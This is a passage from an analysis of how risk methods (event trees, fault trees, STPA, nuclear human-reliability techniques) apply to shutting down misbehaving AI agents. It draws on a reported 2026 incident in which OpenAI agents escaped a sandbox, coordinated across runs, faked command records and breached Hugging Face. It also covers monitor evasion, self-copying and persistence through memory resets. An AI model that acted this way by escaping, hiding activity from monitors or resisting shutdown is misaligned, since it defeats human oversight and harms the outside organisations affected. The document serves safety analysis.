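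From late May, analysts could have anticipated coordination between runs, because an OpenAI team had watched it happen. An analyst who updated the tree after every anomaly would have had to replace "one agent" with "all runs that share a service" about six weeks before the breach. Updating the tree this way requires the people who see anomalies to report them to whoever maintains it.

### Allowing for hindsight

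The division above between what the trees would have shown and what they would have missed is a judgement made in hindsight, and the right boxes for a fault tree are easy to find after reading an incident report. A fairer test would give an analyst OpenAI's procedures as they stood in April 2026 and no information about what followed. Nobody has published such a test.

The decision on 27 June also looked different at the time. The evaluation asked agents to exploit software, so responders may have thought that scanning a network was roughly what such agents do. OpenAI's verdict differs between its two accounts. The technical report says some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while the shorter summary says they "should have".

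One of the outside investigators called the incident "absolutely wild" on the blog Planned Obsolescence and discussed what had been surprising about it.

To judge the June decision fairly, an analyst would also need to know how many similar alarms staff had correctly dismissed. Casar asked OpenAI how many times its models had gained unauthorised internet access during training or evaluation, and he writes that the company declined to count the earlier cases. That count would help an analyst estimate how often the initiating event occurs. Without it, outsiders cannot tell whether the staff were careless or made a routine choice that happened to go wrong.

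Early accounts of an incident can leave out a failed decision. The timeline that Willison assembled on 7 August from OpenAI's conference talk goes from the events of 26 June to the outage of 4 July and omits the alarm in between. An event tree built from it would show a detection problem but omit the decision not to stop. Companies should record every alarm that staff dismiss, and the reason, because a decision to do nothing leaves few other traces.

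### Would the present monitoring have caught it?

OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI later tested this claim by replaying the recorded activity through its expanded monitoring system. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before the breach.

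The review by METR and Redwood cannot confirm this, because its agreed scope excluded the effectiveness of safeguards and OpenAI's planned remedies, and the investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication. Their evidence does make the claim plausible. The agents discussed the message board, the cheating and the attack openly in their reasoning, which they seemed uninterested in disguising. More than 50 agents were using the board within a few hours of its first message. A monitor could miss most of their transcripts and still send a page, because it needs to recognise only one agent. The commentary *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* also concludes that reasonable monitoring would have caught the activity.

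The investigators also used AI models to search the transcripts for faked command records, in which an agent appears to run one command while running another. They found such records in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, but the search missed several cases, including one by the agent that had started the main board. All the faked records they found were small tests. OpenAI writes that no attempt it observed affected the logs its monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with the altered records in the transcripts OpenAI supplied, unless the monitors read a different record.

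The replay is also a favourable test. OpenAI used lessons from the incident to improve how its monitors recognise this kind of behaviour. If the monitor in the replay included those improvements, OpenAI tested them on the same incident they were based on. A replay of one incident also cannot show how many false pages the same settings would send in an ordinary week.

According to OpenAI's own chronology, agents reached the internet at 00:06 UTC on 8 July and first extracted data from Hugging Face's servers about 76 hours later, at 04:38 on 11 July. An alert half an hour after they reached the internet would have given about three days' warning. OpenAI therefore seems to have counted its "more than 30 hours" from a later escape, perhaps one that its report places on the night of 9 July. Whether the monitor would then have paged "in time" depends on whose systems the success criterion covers.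 An alert that night would have been early enough for Hugging Face but too late for a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, because agents had been running code in that customer's application since 08:30 that morning.

More importantly, the claim concerns only the detect stage. Staff received an alarm on 27 June, two weeks before the breach, and let the run continue. OpenAI's later 30-minute default-to-stop rule addresses that failure more directly than a faster monitor does.

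Business Today reports that in a later case, in September, a model in training reached the live internet, the monitor flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. Detection worked, but the report does not show how soon the run stopped. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* mentions a recent incident in which an AI "kill switch" failed to stop an agent, but it gives no details, so the case cannot be used to put a number on the execute stage.

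The result may not apply to newer models either, because a monitor that reads reasoning will do worse if the reasoning reveals less. In a letter to OpenAI, US Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) cites the company's disclosure that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, is "less monitorable".

### How far the outside review reaches

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and read about 1,300 transcripts, nearly all from 7 July or later. Their review therefore supports the dates of the agents' activity between 7 and 13 July. What staff knew and decided in May, June and late July matters most for the event tree, and the evidence for it comes almost entirely from OpenAI.

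Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, call the limits of the investigation "terrifying". Casar objects that the investigators could not examine the message boards of May or the compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure after 13 July. METR's staff knew that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in. They write that this affected some judgement calls in the drafting, but they stand by their conclusions.

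There was so much material that they also had to delegate much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They noticed no lies in its analysis but could not rule them out. In fault-tree terms, the model was a component shared by the incident and its review. A company that plans to investigate its own incidents this way should have a different model available and enough people to check samples by hand.

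### Late detection and late notice

The five stages do not include telling the owners of the systems an agent has entered. This matters because only the owners can change their systems' keys and look for damage.

Hugging Face had to protect itself without knowing who was attacking. It cut off the agents on 13 July and published an account on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents on 20 July, when it reported some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because of the attack. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) puts the delay at about a week. OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it found out, so late detection caused almost all of the delay.

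A company can also detect an incident before it discloses it. Blumenthal cites researchers who found that agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's had made nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website. The researchers suggest that OpenAI knew by June and took steps to cut off access, and Blumenthal asks why it did not disclose this.

The trees can also be applied to a second case, in which AI agents accessed a portal of Medicare, the US public health insurance programme, on 18 June 2026. The access was detected late, and the portal's operator was then notified late. It happened between the May sighting and the June alarm, so even a perfect decision on 27 June would have come nine days too late to prevent it. An analyst who recorded only when the activity stopped would miss how the two delays kept the operator from responding to the intrusion.

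The company in the running example could add a *notify* branch straight after detection, since it can warn others before it knows whether its attempt to stop the agent has worked. The branch might count as a success, for example, if the owner of every outside system the agent reached hears about the incident within four hours of the page. To meet that target, the company needs a record of outgoing connections that the agent cannot alter, and a contact at each organisation who will answer. The proposed AI Kill Switch Act appears to start its legal deadline only when a company becomes aware of an incident, so the deadline would not address any delay before then.

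The undetected path also needs a branch for outsiders who notice the agent, as Hugging Face did, though only after losing data. If outside organisations caught and blocked a quarter (an invented figure) of the incidents the monitor missed, the share contained would rise from 0.60 to 0.60 + 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.65. The company should report that extra 0.05 separately, because it depends on other organisations' defences and could disappear if the next target is less well protected.

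## When the stages are not well defined

The company in the running example has already authorized one engineer to order the stop, written down the threshold for ordering it, and defined "stopped" by three conditions. If an AI system were running on machines owned by several firms in several countries, perhaps nobody would have decided any of this before the emergency began. An analyst could still draw an event tree for the response, but some of its branches would have no clear meaning, and the total might have none either.

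### No agreed threshold

*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, looks at how developers and governments would respond to a *loss of control*. The study uses the term for situations in which human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic results. It finds no clear threshold at which such an incident should trigger an emergency response. Developers' safety frameworks take different approaches to escalation, and there is no consensus on the best warning signs.

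The term "loss of control" is part of the difficulty. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) reports that the term already appears in Californian law and in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, but that policymakers have no shared understanding of it that they could act on. RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* reports that participants named pre-agreed escalation thresholds among their priorities after working through a simulated crisis.

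Without a threshold, the decide stage has no success criterion. Suppose the company's records contain 20 alarms about agents that really were misbehaving, and staff stopped the agent in time in nine of these cases. One reviewer thinks a stop is necessary only when an agent is about to copy data out of the company. That describes ten of the cases, and staff stopped the agent in time in eight of them, so this reviewer calculates a 20% failure rate for the decide stage. Another reviewer thinks any login to a system outside the agent's task is enough, which covers all 20 cases and gives a failure rate of 55%. With the other illustrative numbers unchanged, the share of contained incidents is 0.53 using the first reviewer's rate and 0.30 using the second's.

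More records would reduce the statistical error in each figure but would not remove the difference between them, because the reviewers disagree about what to count. They would also disagree about how many dangerous incidents the company has in a year, since an incident belongs in the tree only if it required a stop.

Developers do have thresholds for model capabilities. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes policies in which a developer commits in advance to certain precautions once its model reaches a dangerous level of capability. For example, a framework from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI has "yellow lines" that call for more protection and "red lines" that can restrict further development or release. These thresholds apply to a model, usually before anything has gone wrong, so knowing that a model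 crossed a yellow line months ago does little to help an engineer interpret a suspicious log.

Severity scales come closer to what the engineer needs. Zhang and colleagues report that Chinese guidelines for generative AI services sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) links three severity classes to particular scenarios, so that the response can be proportional to the danger. But staff often learn how severe an incident was only after it is over. Ten minutes after an agent logs in to another firm's server, the incident could still prove trivial or disastrous. A threshold for stopping should therefore depend on what staff can see at the time, such as the login or a new access key.

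### Several people who could say yes or no

Authority over a large incident may be divided among the developer, the cloud company that owns the machines, the customer who set the task and one or more governments. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) found that the US government's AI Action Plan leaves open questions about who has authority to do what. The policy institute Chatham House warns that improvising a response entirely from scratch would probably take too long in an AI crisis, and recommends that states have ready-made commitments they can adopt quickly.

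*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise in which a simulated committee of the US National Security Council responded to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. The participants had to work out what the attack meant for national security, discuss courses of action and recommend one. A single branch labelled "decide" would hide these steps and the later one in which somebody accepts the recommendation.

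Each extra consent also takes time. Suppose that the engineer in the running example is paged at minute 4 but must get approval from outside the company before giving the order, and that each approval takes 20 minutes. The response-time curve from the analysis of the engineer's decision then gives these results, all illustrative:

| Approvals needed, one after another | Minutes left for the engineer | Orders too late | Share contained |
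|---|---|---|---|
| none | 56 | 10% | 0.60 |
| one | 36 | 23% | 0.51 |
| two | 16 | 61% | 0.26 |

The second approval costs much more than the first, because it uses up the minutes in which most engineers would have responded.

The current reporting deadlines, which Zhang and colleagues list, are too long to bring a government into the decision within an hour. California gives large developers 24 hours to report an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and New York's law will give them 72 hours for safety incidents. The European code allows two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. These rules may help a government manage the aftermath or warn others, but the analyst should draw a branch for a government decision in a fast incident only if a quicker channel exists.

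Divided authority can also change the order of events. The stop order in the running example disables any known triggers before it ends the agent's processes, because some programs start a new task when the agent goes silent. A cloud company that saw the attack first might cut the agent off without disabling those triggers, as the developer's software would have done, and so start the new tasks. Suppose the cloud company acts first in 30% of incidents, and execution then fails 20% of the time instead of 2%. The average failure rate for execution becomes 0.7 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.20 = 0.074, and the share of contained incidents falls from 0.60 to 0.57.

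An analyst who put only the 0.074 into the tree would get the right total and might recommend better stop software. A separate branch for who acts first shows that an agreement with the cloud company would remove the whole loss. This works for two parties, but three can act in six orders, and the analyst would have to estimate how often each occurs.

Legal authority is not always usable either. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026), an analysis of how AI-related failures could grow into catastrophes, points out that an organisation can keep the right and the physical means to stop a system but find it increasingly hard to do so, because it has no other way to do the work. A name in the "who decides" column is therefore weak evidence that the person would give the order. It would be better to know whether the organisation has ever run for a day without the system.

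### Activity beyond the developer's machines

In the same paper, Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish between stopping a component and stopping the process it takes part in. They accept that an off switch is a practical safeguard for a model on known machines. The switch relies on people recognising the danger in time, tracing it to machines they can reach, and stopping it without creating a worse hazard.

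Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, consider what would happen if those conditions failed. All three work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international halt to dangerous AI development. In their optimistic case, a rogue AI has spread to a few data centres that are easy to find, and shutting it down is fairly simple. In the pessimistic case, many copies run on personal computers or on a network of hijacked machines, and finding them all could be "very difficult or effectively impossible".

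Their ratings of the available technology show the same contrast. They see no technological hurdle to controls inside data centres, such as switches that disable the chips, but they think even working prototypes are lacking for monitoring or restricting ordinary consumers' computers. These ratings are their own preliminary estimates.

The tree for the running example has no stage for finding the agent, because the company's register is supposed to list every machine involved. An analyst who extends the tree to a widespread system has to add a *locate* stage between decide and execute. Its probability depends heavily on the number of copies, as some invented figures illustrate. If responders find each copy with probability 0.95, and the searches are independent, they find all of ten copies with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60, and all of fifty with probability 0.08. With ten copies, the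 new stage alone would cut the share of contained incidents from 0.60 to 0.36.

Responders may have to find every copy, because a single remaining copy could start others, and they have no way to know that they have found them all. "No process runs anywhere" is a good definition of shutdown, but it is useless as a success criterion if nobody can check it. A criterion for this case might require that responders have ended every copy they know of, that no stolen key still works, and that no new activity appears for 30 days. An incident that meets this criterion should be assigned the end state "no known copies" rather than "contained".

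Barnett and colleagues also list measures that would make the search easier by limiting how far a system could spread. For example, cloud providers and online platforms for payments and work could check that customers are real people, and governments could run publicity campaigns asking people not to cooperate with a rogue AI. These measures have to be in place before the incident, so they belong in the fault tree for the locate stage.

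As last resorts, the paper mentions shutting down parts of the electricity grid, cyber weapons that reach many machines, and electromagnetic weapons that disable electronics over a wide area. Barnett and colleagues are not sure that any of these would work. If one did, the tree would need an end state for an AI that people stopped by doing enormous damage, because leaving a region without electricity should not be counted as a success. The prospect of that outcome would probably also slow the decision.

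### Adding a hold stage, and a loop

The first tree for the running example left out the hold stage. Suppose that something brings the agent back in 25% of the incidents that the company has contained. The share of incidents in which the company contains the agent and keeps it contained is:

0.80 × 0.90 × 0.98 × 0.85 × 0.75 ≈ 0.45

The probability of success was 0.60 before the analyst added the stage, so the estimated number of successes a year falls from 2.4 to 1.8, again with illustrative numbers. The monitor, the engineer and the stop command work as well as they did, and the agents were already coming back before the analyst added the stage. The result of an event tree depends on its list of stages as well as on the probabilities.

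Adding a stage lowers the total only when the new stage is a requirement that the old tree ignored. Splitting an existing stage leaves the total unchanged. If the analyst replaces "detect" with "the monitor notices the agent" and "the page arrives", the two new probabilities still have to multiply to 0.80. A company can therefore make its published figure look better by leaving out a requirement, perhaps without noticing. Two companies' figures are comparable only if their trees have the same requirements.

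A failed hold may not end the incident. The agent is running again, so the monitor may catch it again, and the path then returns to the start of the tree. Many response plans contain a cycle. Zhang and colleagues describe China's four emergency phases (prevention, monitoring, response and recovery) as a loop. A cycle that takes months is not a problem, because the analyst can revise the tree after each incident. A cycle within one incident is harder to draw, because event trees only branch forward.

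Algebra can deal with the simplest case. Let P be the share of incidents that eventually end with the agent contained and held. On each pass, 0.45 of incidents end that way, and in another 0.15 the company contains the agent but it comes back. If every return gives staff a fresh hour and the same chances as before, then:

P = 0.45 + 0.15P, so P = 0.45 / 0.85 ≈ 0.53

If staff do only half as well on the second pass, and get no third, the result is 0.45 + 0.15 × 0.225, or about 0.48. OpenAI's repeated failures in the summer of 2026 give reason to doubt that later passes go as well as the first. If the agent finishes copying the database as soon as it returns, the second pass comes too late to prevent the harm, and the result stays at 0.45.

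This method fails when each pass changes the conditions for the next. Sienicki and Sienicki give the example of a communications failure that delays repairs, which then prolongs the communications failure. In an AI incident, the disturbance might damage the monitoring that staff need to end it. A system that copies itself is another case. Suppose the number of copies doubles every hour and responders then remove a fixed share of them. If they remove 60%, the number after each hour is 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 times what it was, and the outbreak dies out. If they remove 40%, the factor is 1.2 and the outbreak keeps growing. The outcome depends on whether responders remove more than half of the copies each hour. A yes-or-no branch for whether the copies were stopped cannot represent this dependence on the removal rate, so dynamic methods suit such cases better.

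### Failures that nobody can list in advance

A more general objection to using these trees for AI comes from *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts. According to the paper, engineers in nuclear power and aerospace can often specify and bound the ways a system may fail. Advanced AI systems have general abilities and work in open-ended surroundings, so nobody can write a list of their failures and expect it to be nearly complete. Language models can also fail in ways that hide the error, and their reasoning is hard to inspect.

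A model that covers only some of the ways harm can happen will tend to underestimate the risk. The workshop participants suspected that many current methods produce lower bounds for this reason. No objective test shows when a set of scenarios is large enough, even in cybersecurity, where experts have classified attacks for years. Analysts studying loss of control have no past cases to work from.

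Making the tree more detailed does not solve the problem. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model with five parameters has ten pairs that might be correlated, while one with ten parameters has 45. Most models assume that every pair is independent, which is rarely justified. Many participants doubted that the available data could support very detailed models, whose results can look precise while depending on unchecked assumptions.

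The objection is strong, although it is partly a matter of degree. Reviewers of the Reactor Safety Study noted that nobody can prove that a tree is complete, and reactors have surprised their operators more than once. But physics limits what a reactor can do, and its valves do not gain new abilities between analyses.

The five stages describe the response, so a company can write them down without predicting the agent's behaviour. The list of things that might defeat each stage is far less reliable, because it depends on what the agent can do. An analyst should therefore trust the outline of the event tree more than the fault trees beneath it, and should trust even the outline less once the response involves other organisations.

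Jackson and colleagues argue that building a model is still useful, even before anyone puts numbers in it, because the work reveals hidden assumptions, missing evidence and the steps on which everything else depends. For example, an analyst who cannot write a success criterion for the decide stage because it has no threshold has found a defect in the response plan without estimating any probabilities.

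The analyst can leave that branch without a number and use the others to calculate a range for the result. In the running example, if the chance of a timely decision could be anything from 0 to 1, the share of incidents contained lies between 0 and 0.67, where 0.67 assumes an engineer who always orders the stop in time. This range is too wide to describe the company's safety, but it does show that better decisions alone could not raise the share above 0.67.

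If the tree in the running example is incomplete, but its probabilities are right and it leaves out no safeguard, then the 40% of incidents it shows as uncontained is a minimum, because adding the missing failures could only raise the figure. That minimum is enough to justify repairs, but not to justify telling a regulator that the company contains 60% of its incidents. Jackson and colleagues similarly argue that lower bounds can help people choose between safety measures, but that enforcing a limit on risk may need cautious, upper-bound estimates.

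### How nuclear analysts treat guidelines that only advise

When nuclear engineers analyse what happens after a reactor core has been damaged, the stages of the response are not well defined. Engineers divide risk assessment into three levels. Level 1 covers the events that lead to core damage, Level 2 follows the accident from there to a release of radioactive material, and Level 3 estimates the effects on people and the environment.

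Before core damage, operators have emergency procedures that specify what to do. After it, they have severe-accident guidelines, which list options with their advantages and disadvantages. Raganelli and Kirwan, in *Can we quantify human reliability in Level 2 PSA?*, explain that nobody can work out the best action beforehand because the state of the plant can't be known in advance. (PSA, or probabilistic safety assessment, is another name for probabilistic risk assessment.) The head of an emergency team decides what to do, with advice from several groups, and some measures need the agreement of the authorities.

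*Applicability of Simplified Human Reliability Analysis Methods for Severe Accidents* (Boring, St. Germain and colleagues, 2015) lists further differences. Decisions move from the control room to a technical support centre. Instruments may be broken or wrong, and radiation may keep people away from the equipment. Before core damage, some course of action would usually prevent it, but afterwards staff may have to choose between bad outcomes. An AI emergency involving several companies would share many of these features.

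The standards for human reliability analysis offer little help with these actions, and analysts have mostly borrowed Level 1 methods or asked experts. According to Raganelli and Kirwan, an analyst may have to judge a single broad action, such as starting a pump, without a breakdown into smaller tasks. Some Spanish plants used THERP, a method in which analysts look up an error rate for each small step. Boring and colleagues think this probably stretches THERP beyond its purpose, because its tables do not match many situations that arise after core damage.

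*Modification of the SPAR-H Method to Support HRA for Level 2 PSA* (St. Germain, Boring and colleagues, 2016) proposed rules for using SPAR-H after core damage. The researchers kept the method's multipliers but removed the options they considered unrealistic. The analyst may no longer assume low stress, highly trained staff, an obvious diagnosis or unusually good equipment. Once an emergency organisation takes charge, the case counts as at least moderately complex, because messages have further to travel and more people give instructions. At Fukushima in 2011, guidance from the plant's owner added to the confusion. If the key readings come from remote instruments, the analyst should consider the highest level of complexity.

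In the running example, these rules would raise the best-case error rate for judging an alarm from 0.01 to 0.02. If the engineer also had to rely on readings from other companies' machines, the rate would be 0.10, the illustrative rate for a highly complex case under high stress.

The main benefit of the new rules is that two analysts who follow them are more likely to reach the same figure, which will also be somewhat more cautious. In an earlier trial on a small sample of actions, unmodified SPAR-H gave error rates similar to those in a plant's own Level 2 model. That is mildly reassuring, but the trial compared estimates with other estimates, not with what operators really did. St. Germain and colleagues call their proposal an initial concept. Chinese engineers have worked on the same problem. *Application of SPAR-H Method in Level 2 PSA-HRA*, by Liu, He and colleagues, describes how to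 choose the eight SPAR-H factors for actions in severe-accident guidelines.

In ATHEANA (A Technique for Human Event Analysis), a method from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the analyst looks for an *error-forcing context*, a combination of conditions in which an unsafe action would seem right to a competent person. Experts who know the context then estimate how likely that action is. *Philosophy of ATHEANA* (Bley, Kolaczkowski and colleagues) presents the method as a way to combine psychology with engineering and risk assessment, so that an analysis can reflect how people perform in real accidents. *ATHEANA User's Guide* (Forester, Kolaczkowski and colleagues, 2007) sets out the procedure.

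The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island is the kind of case the method is meant to find. Coolant was escaping through a valve at the top of the pressuriser, a tank that controls the pressure in the reactor. This was not the leak operators expected. They saw the water level in the pressuriser rising, so they believed the system was filling up. The NRC's ATHEANA summary of the accident describes this as a deviation from the expected scenario that misled the operators.

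An AI company could run the same search. Suppose an engineer orders a stop and the agent's network traffic falls to nothing. The engineer would naturally conclude that the stop had worked, but the traffic would also vanish if the agent had moved to a machine that the company does not monitor. Raganelli and Kirwan report that in SPAR-H, misleading feedback can multiply an error rate by up to 50, for example from 0.01 to 0.50. They add that a simulator trial with licensed operators supported an effect of about this size. An analyst who found such a context would do better to give the engineer a second source of evidence than to argue about the exact multiplier.

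IDHEAS-ECA, the regulator's newer method, has a separate category for coordination between teams, where the analyst can record the delays and misunderstandings that come with divided authority. The analyst still has to describe the situation the teams will face, which is the hard part when the response is undefined.

Raganelli and Kirwan answer the question in their title with a tentative yes, but say that analysts are mostly making "educated guesses". Very few people have been through a severe accident, so most of the experts are judging something they haven't experienced, and two groups might well give very different answers. Raganelli and Kirwan would put more effort into good instruments and into training that exposes operators to confusing situations with normal resources missing.

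They also revive a British project from the 1990s called DORRET, which studied how operators recover from accidents that last many hours. Its team examined 78 relevant incidents, chosen from more than 5,400, and suggested six stages:

1. People recognise that they need to act.
2. They recognise what their options are.
3. They understand how complicated each option is and what it would lead to.
4. They decide, with support from others.
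5. The organisation proves able to respond.
6. Somebody checks whether the action worked, which leads back to the first stage.

The five stages used for AI shutdown don't include finding an option, because a company with a stop command has already chosen one. If an agent has spread beyond the reach of that command, staff have to find another. At Fukushima, workers used car batteries to power important instruments, a step that event trees are unlikely to have included. An analyst can add a "find an option" stage for such incidents, even if its probability can't be estimated.

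### Testing whether a tree is fit to use

Nobody can yet check a model of catastrophic AI incidents against a record of such catastrophes. Jackson and colleagues suggest checking whether the model is at least stable and consistent. For a shutdown tree, that leads to three tests that a company could run in a few weeks.

To check whether the stages are well defined, the company can give its written procedure to two teams, who draw their trees separately and then compare them. If only one team includes a stage for telling the cloud provider, the procedure is probably unclear about who has to do that. Every difference should lead to a change in the procedure or a written reason for choosing one version. Agreement proves less than disagreement, especially if the teams are alike, so one team should include somebody from outside the company.

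*Can people judge each branch from the records?* Two reviewers take the same past incidents or drills and mark each stage as a success or a failure, without talking to each other. The simple rate of agreement can be misleading. Suppose that they agree on 16 of 20 decisions, or 80%, and that each of them marked 80% of the decisions as successes. Two people who marked successes at random at that rate would agree 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. *Cohen's kappa*, a standard measure, corrects for this:

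(0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.38

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. At 0.38, the reviewers are applying different criteria much of the time, and the company should rewrite the criterion before it estimates a probability for that stage. If the reviewers cannot mark a stage because the logs do not cover it, the company first needs logs that do.

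Two models that divide the stages differently can give very different totals and still rank the same repair as most helpful. Jackson and colleagues regard this agreement as a good sign, and think it may matter more for decisions than the accuracy of either total. Kancev and Hausherr (2025), in *HRA-Methodology Comparison on a Practical, Realistic-NPP Model Implementation*, applied a related test to the Gösgen nuclear plant in Switzerland. They replaced one human reliability method with another for some of the operators' actions and calculated the effect on the whole plant's risk.

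The table compares three trees for the running example: the original, one with a hold stage, and one in which an agent that comes back gets a fresh response with the same chances. For each tree, it gives the share of incidents that end well if one stage becomes perfect. All figures are illustrative.

| Stage made perfect | No hold stage | Hold stage, no second chance | Hold stage with a loop |
|---|---|---|---|
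| none | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| detect | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| verify | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| decide | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| execute | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| hold | not in the tree | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The totals differ a good deal across the three drawings, but detect, verify, decide and execute rank in the same order in all of them, so the company can be fairly confident that it should improve the monitor before the stop command. The rank of the hold stage changes. Fixing it is the most valuable repair if a returning agent gets no second response, but only about as valuable as perfecting the decide stage if it does. Before spending money on the hold stage, the company should find out what its staff would do if an agent came back, and how much time they would have.

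## Methods for what a tree cannot show

The trees for the running example treat each part of a response as either working or failing, but some accidents happen while every part does what its designers intended. In 2012 a Tupolev airliner landed in Moscow in a crosswind, so softly that the switches that sense weight on the wheels did not activate. The thrust reversers, which slow an aircraft on the ground, therefore stayed shut, as they should in the air. The pilots assumed the reversers had opened and applied high engine power to stop sooner. The aircraft sped up instead and hit an embankment.

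Leveson and Thomas (2018) describe the Moscow accident in their handbook for System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). The method looks for commands that are unsafe in the circumstances, whether or not anything has broken. An analyst could draw a fault tree of the accident only after thinking of the soft landing, and would not think of it from a list of parts that can break.

### STPA in four steps

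The company in the running example can already stop an agent that its monitor has identified. It might also want an order to use when nobody yet knows which agent is responsible for an incident. Suppose it adds a "pause the service" order, which suspends every agent in one data-centre region until the engineer lifts the pause.

In this step, analysts name the losses and hazards. A loss is an outcome that a stakeholder finds unacceptable. A hazard is a system state that will lead to a loss if the surrounding conditions are bad enough. For the agent service, the losses might be that outsiders obtain customer data and that customers lose work they depend on. One hazard is then that an agent acting outside its task can reach customer data, and another is that agents are idle when a customer has no fallback. Reversing a hazard gives a *constraint*, such as "an agent acting outside its task must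 not be able to reach customer data". Leveson and Thomas advise listing no more than about seven to ten hazards and not mentioning individual components in them. A broken pager, for example, is a possible cause of a hazard, so it belongs in the last step.

*Draw the control structure.* This is a diagram of who or what gives orders to whom, and what information comes back.

```
On-call engineer
   ↓ pause, resume            ↑ pages, list of running jobs
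Stop software
   ↓ suspend and restart      ↑ status of each job
Agents in the east and west regions
```

Every controller has a *process model*, meaning its beliefs about what it controls. The analyst works out which beliefs each decision requires and which information supports them. For example, to lift a pause safely, the engineer must know whether a harmful task is still queued. The diagram has no arrow for that information, so the analyst has found a flaw before considering any unsafe commands.

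*List the unsafe control actions.* STPA gives four ways in which any order can be unsafe.

| How the order is unsafe | "Pause the service" |
|---|---|
| not given | An agent is copying customer data and the engineer does not pause its region. |
| given wrongly | The engineer pauses a region over a false alarm while a hospital there has no fallback. |
| given too early, too late or out of order | The engineer pauses the region after the data has gone, or before the stop software has disabled a trigger that starts a new task when an agent falls silent. |
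| stopped too soon or kept on too long | The engineer lifts the pause with a harmful task still in the queue, or leaves it on until customers' own systems begin to fail. |

To find the causes, the analyst asks four questions about each entry. Why might the controller give an unsafe order despite having correct information? Why might the information be wrong or late? What could keep a correct order from getting through? If it does get through, why might the system not respond as expected? The last question covers cases where programs that an agent started keep running after the agent has paused.

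### A correct procedure and a mistaken picture

At minute 4 of an incident, the monitor pages the engineer about suspicious traffic from one customer's account. The list of running jobs shows one job for the account, in the east region. The list refreshes every ten minutes, and since the last refresh the scheduler has moved the job to the west region to balance the load. The engineer follows the written procedure and pauses the east region. The stop software suspends every job there and the checker correctly confirms that the region is quiet, but the customer's job keeps copying data in the west region.

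The scheduler, the list, the stop software, the checker and the engineer all did what the company required, so making any of them more reliable would not help. The company could instead block the scheduler from moving jobs out of an account with an open alarm, or make the pause apply to the account's jobs wherever they run.

Once somebody has thought of this case, it can go into a fault tree like any other basic event. If the scheduler moves a job every two hours on average, and the list is on average five minutes old, the list will show the wrong region about 4% of the time. That is twice the stop command's failure rate in the running example, though both figures are invented.

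### What STPA has found about AI systems

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applies the method to an AI agent that does research inside the company that built it. The agent can read and write the company's code and browse the web, and nobody knows whether it is trustworthy. Mylius focused on one loss, the theft of intellectual property, and on one of 18 hazards, in which the agent sends sensitive data outside the company. He traced the causes of four unsafe control actions.

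In one scenario, the safety team delays shutting the agent down after it tries to send data out. Mylius suggests that security staff may lack the authority to insist on a shutdown when research managers resist, or that pressure for fast progress may conflict with the security rules. A fault tree might have combined both causes in a single box labeled "staff too slow". They need different remedies, because a company can fix the first by changing who may order a shutdown, but the second depends on what the company rewards.

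In another of the four, the agent stores notes in local files so that they survive when the company resets the agent's memory. A year later, OpenAI's agents similarly left messages that later runs could use. One match from a long list is weak evidence that the method predicts incidents, but a developer that had read the list would have had a reason to look for such notes.

Mylius does not claim that only STPA could have found these causes. He compared the STPA analysis with an outline of a safety argument for the same agent, and that outline was never meant to be complete.

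*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) provides prompts for the last step. STAMP, the theory behind STPA, treats an accident as a failure to keep a system within its safety constraints. For each part of a control loop (the controller's rules, its process model, the thing it controls, the sensors, the means of acting and the delays), the prompts suggest how features particular to AI could lead to a loss of control. The researchers tried the prompts on an imagined intelligence agency that uses AI agents to monitor chats.

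The prompts cover one simple kind of control loop. Barrett and colleagues say they have not fully dealt with systems with several AI agents, self-improvement, no single controller, or a controller that is part human and part AI. An analyst could use the prompts for one agent in the running example, but would need more than the prompts for an incident like OpenAI's, in which hundreds of agents cooperated.

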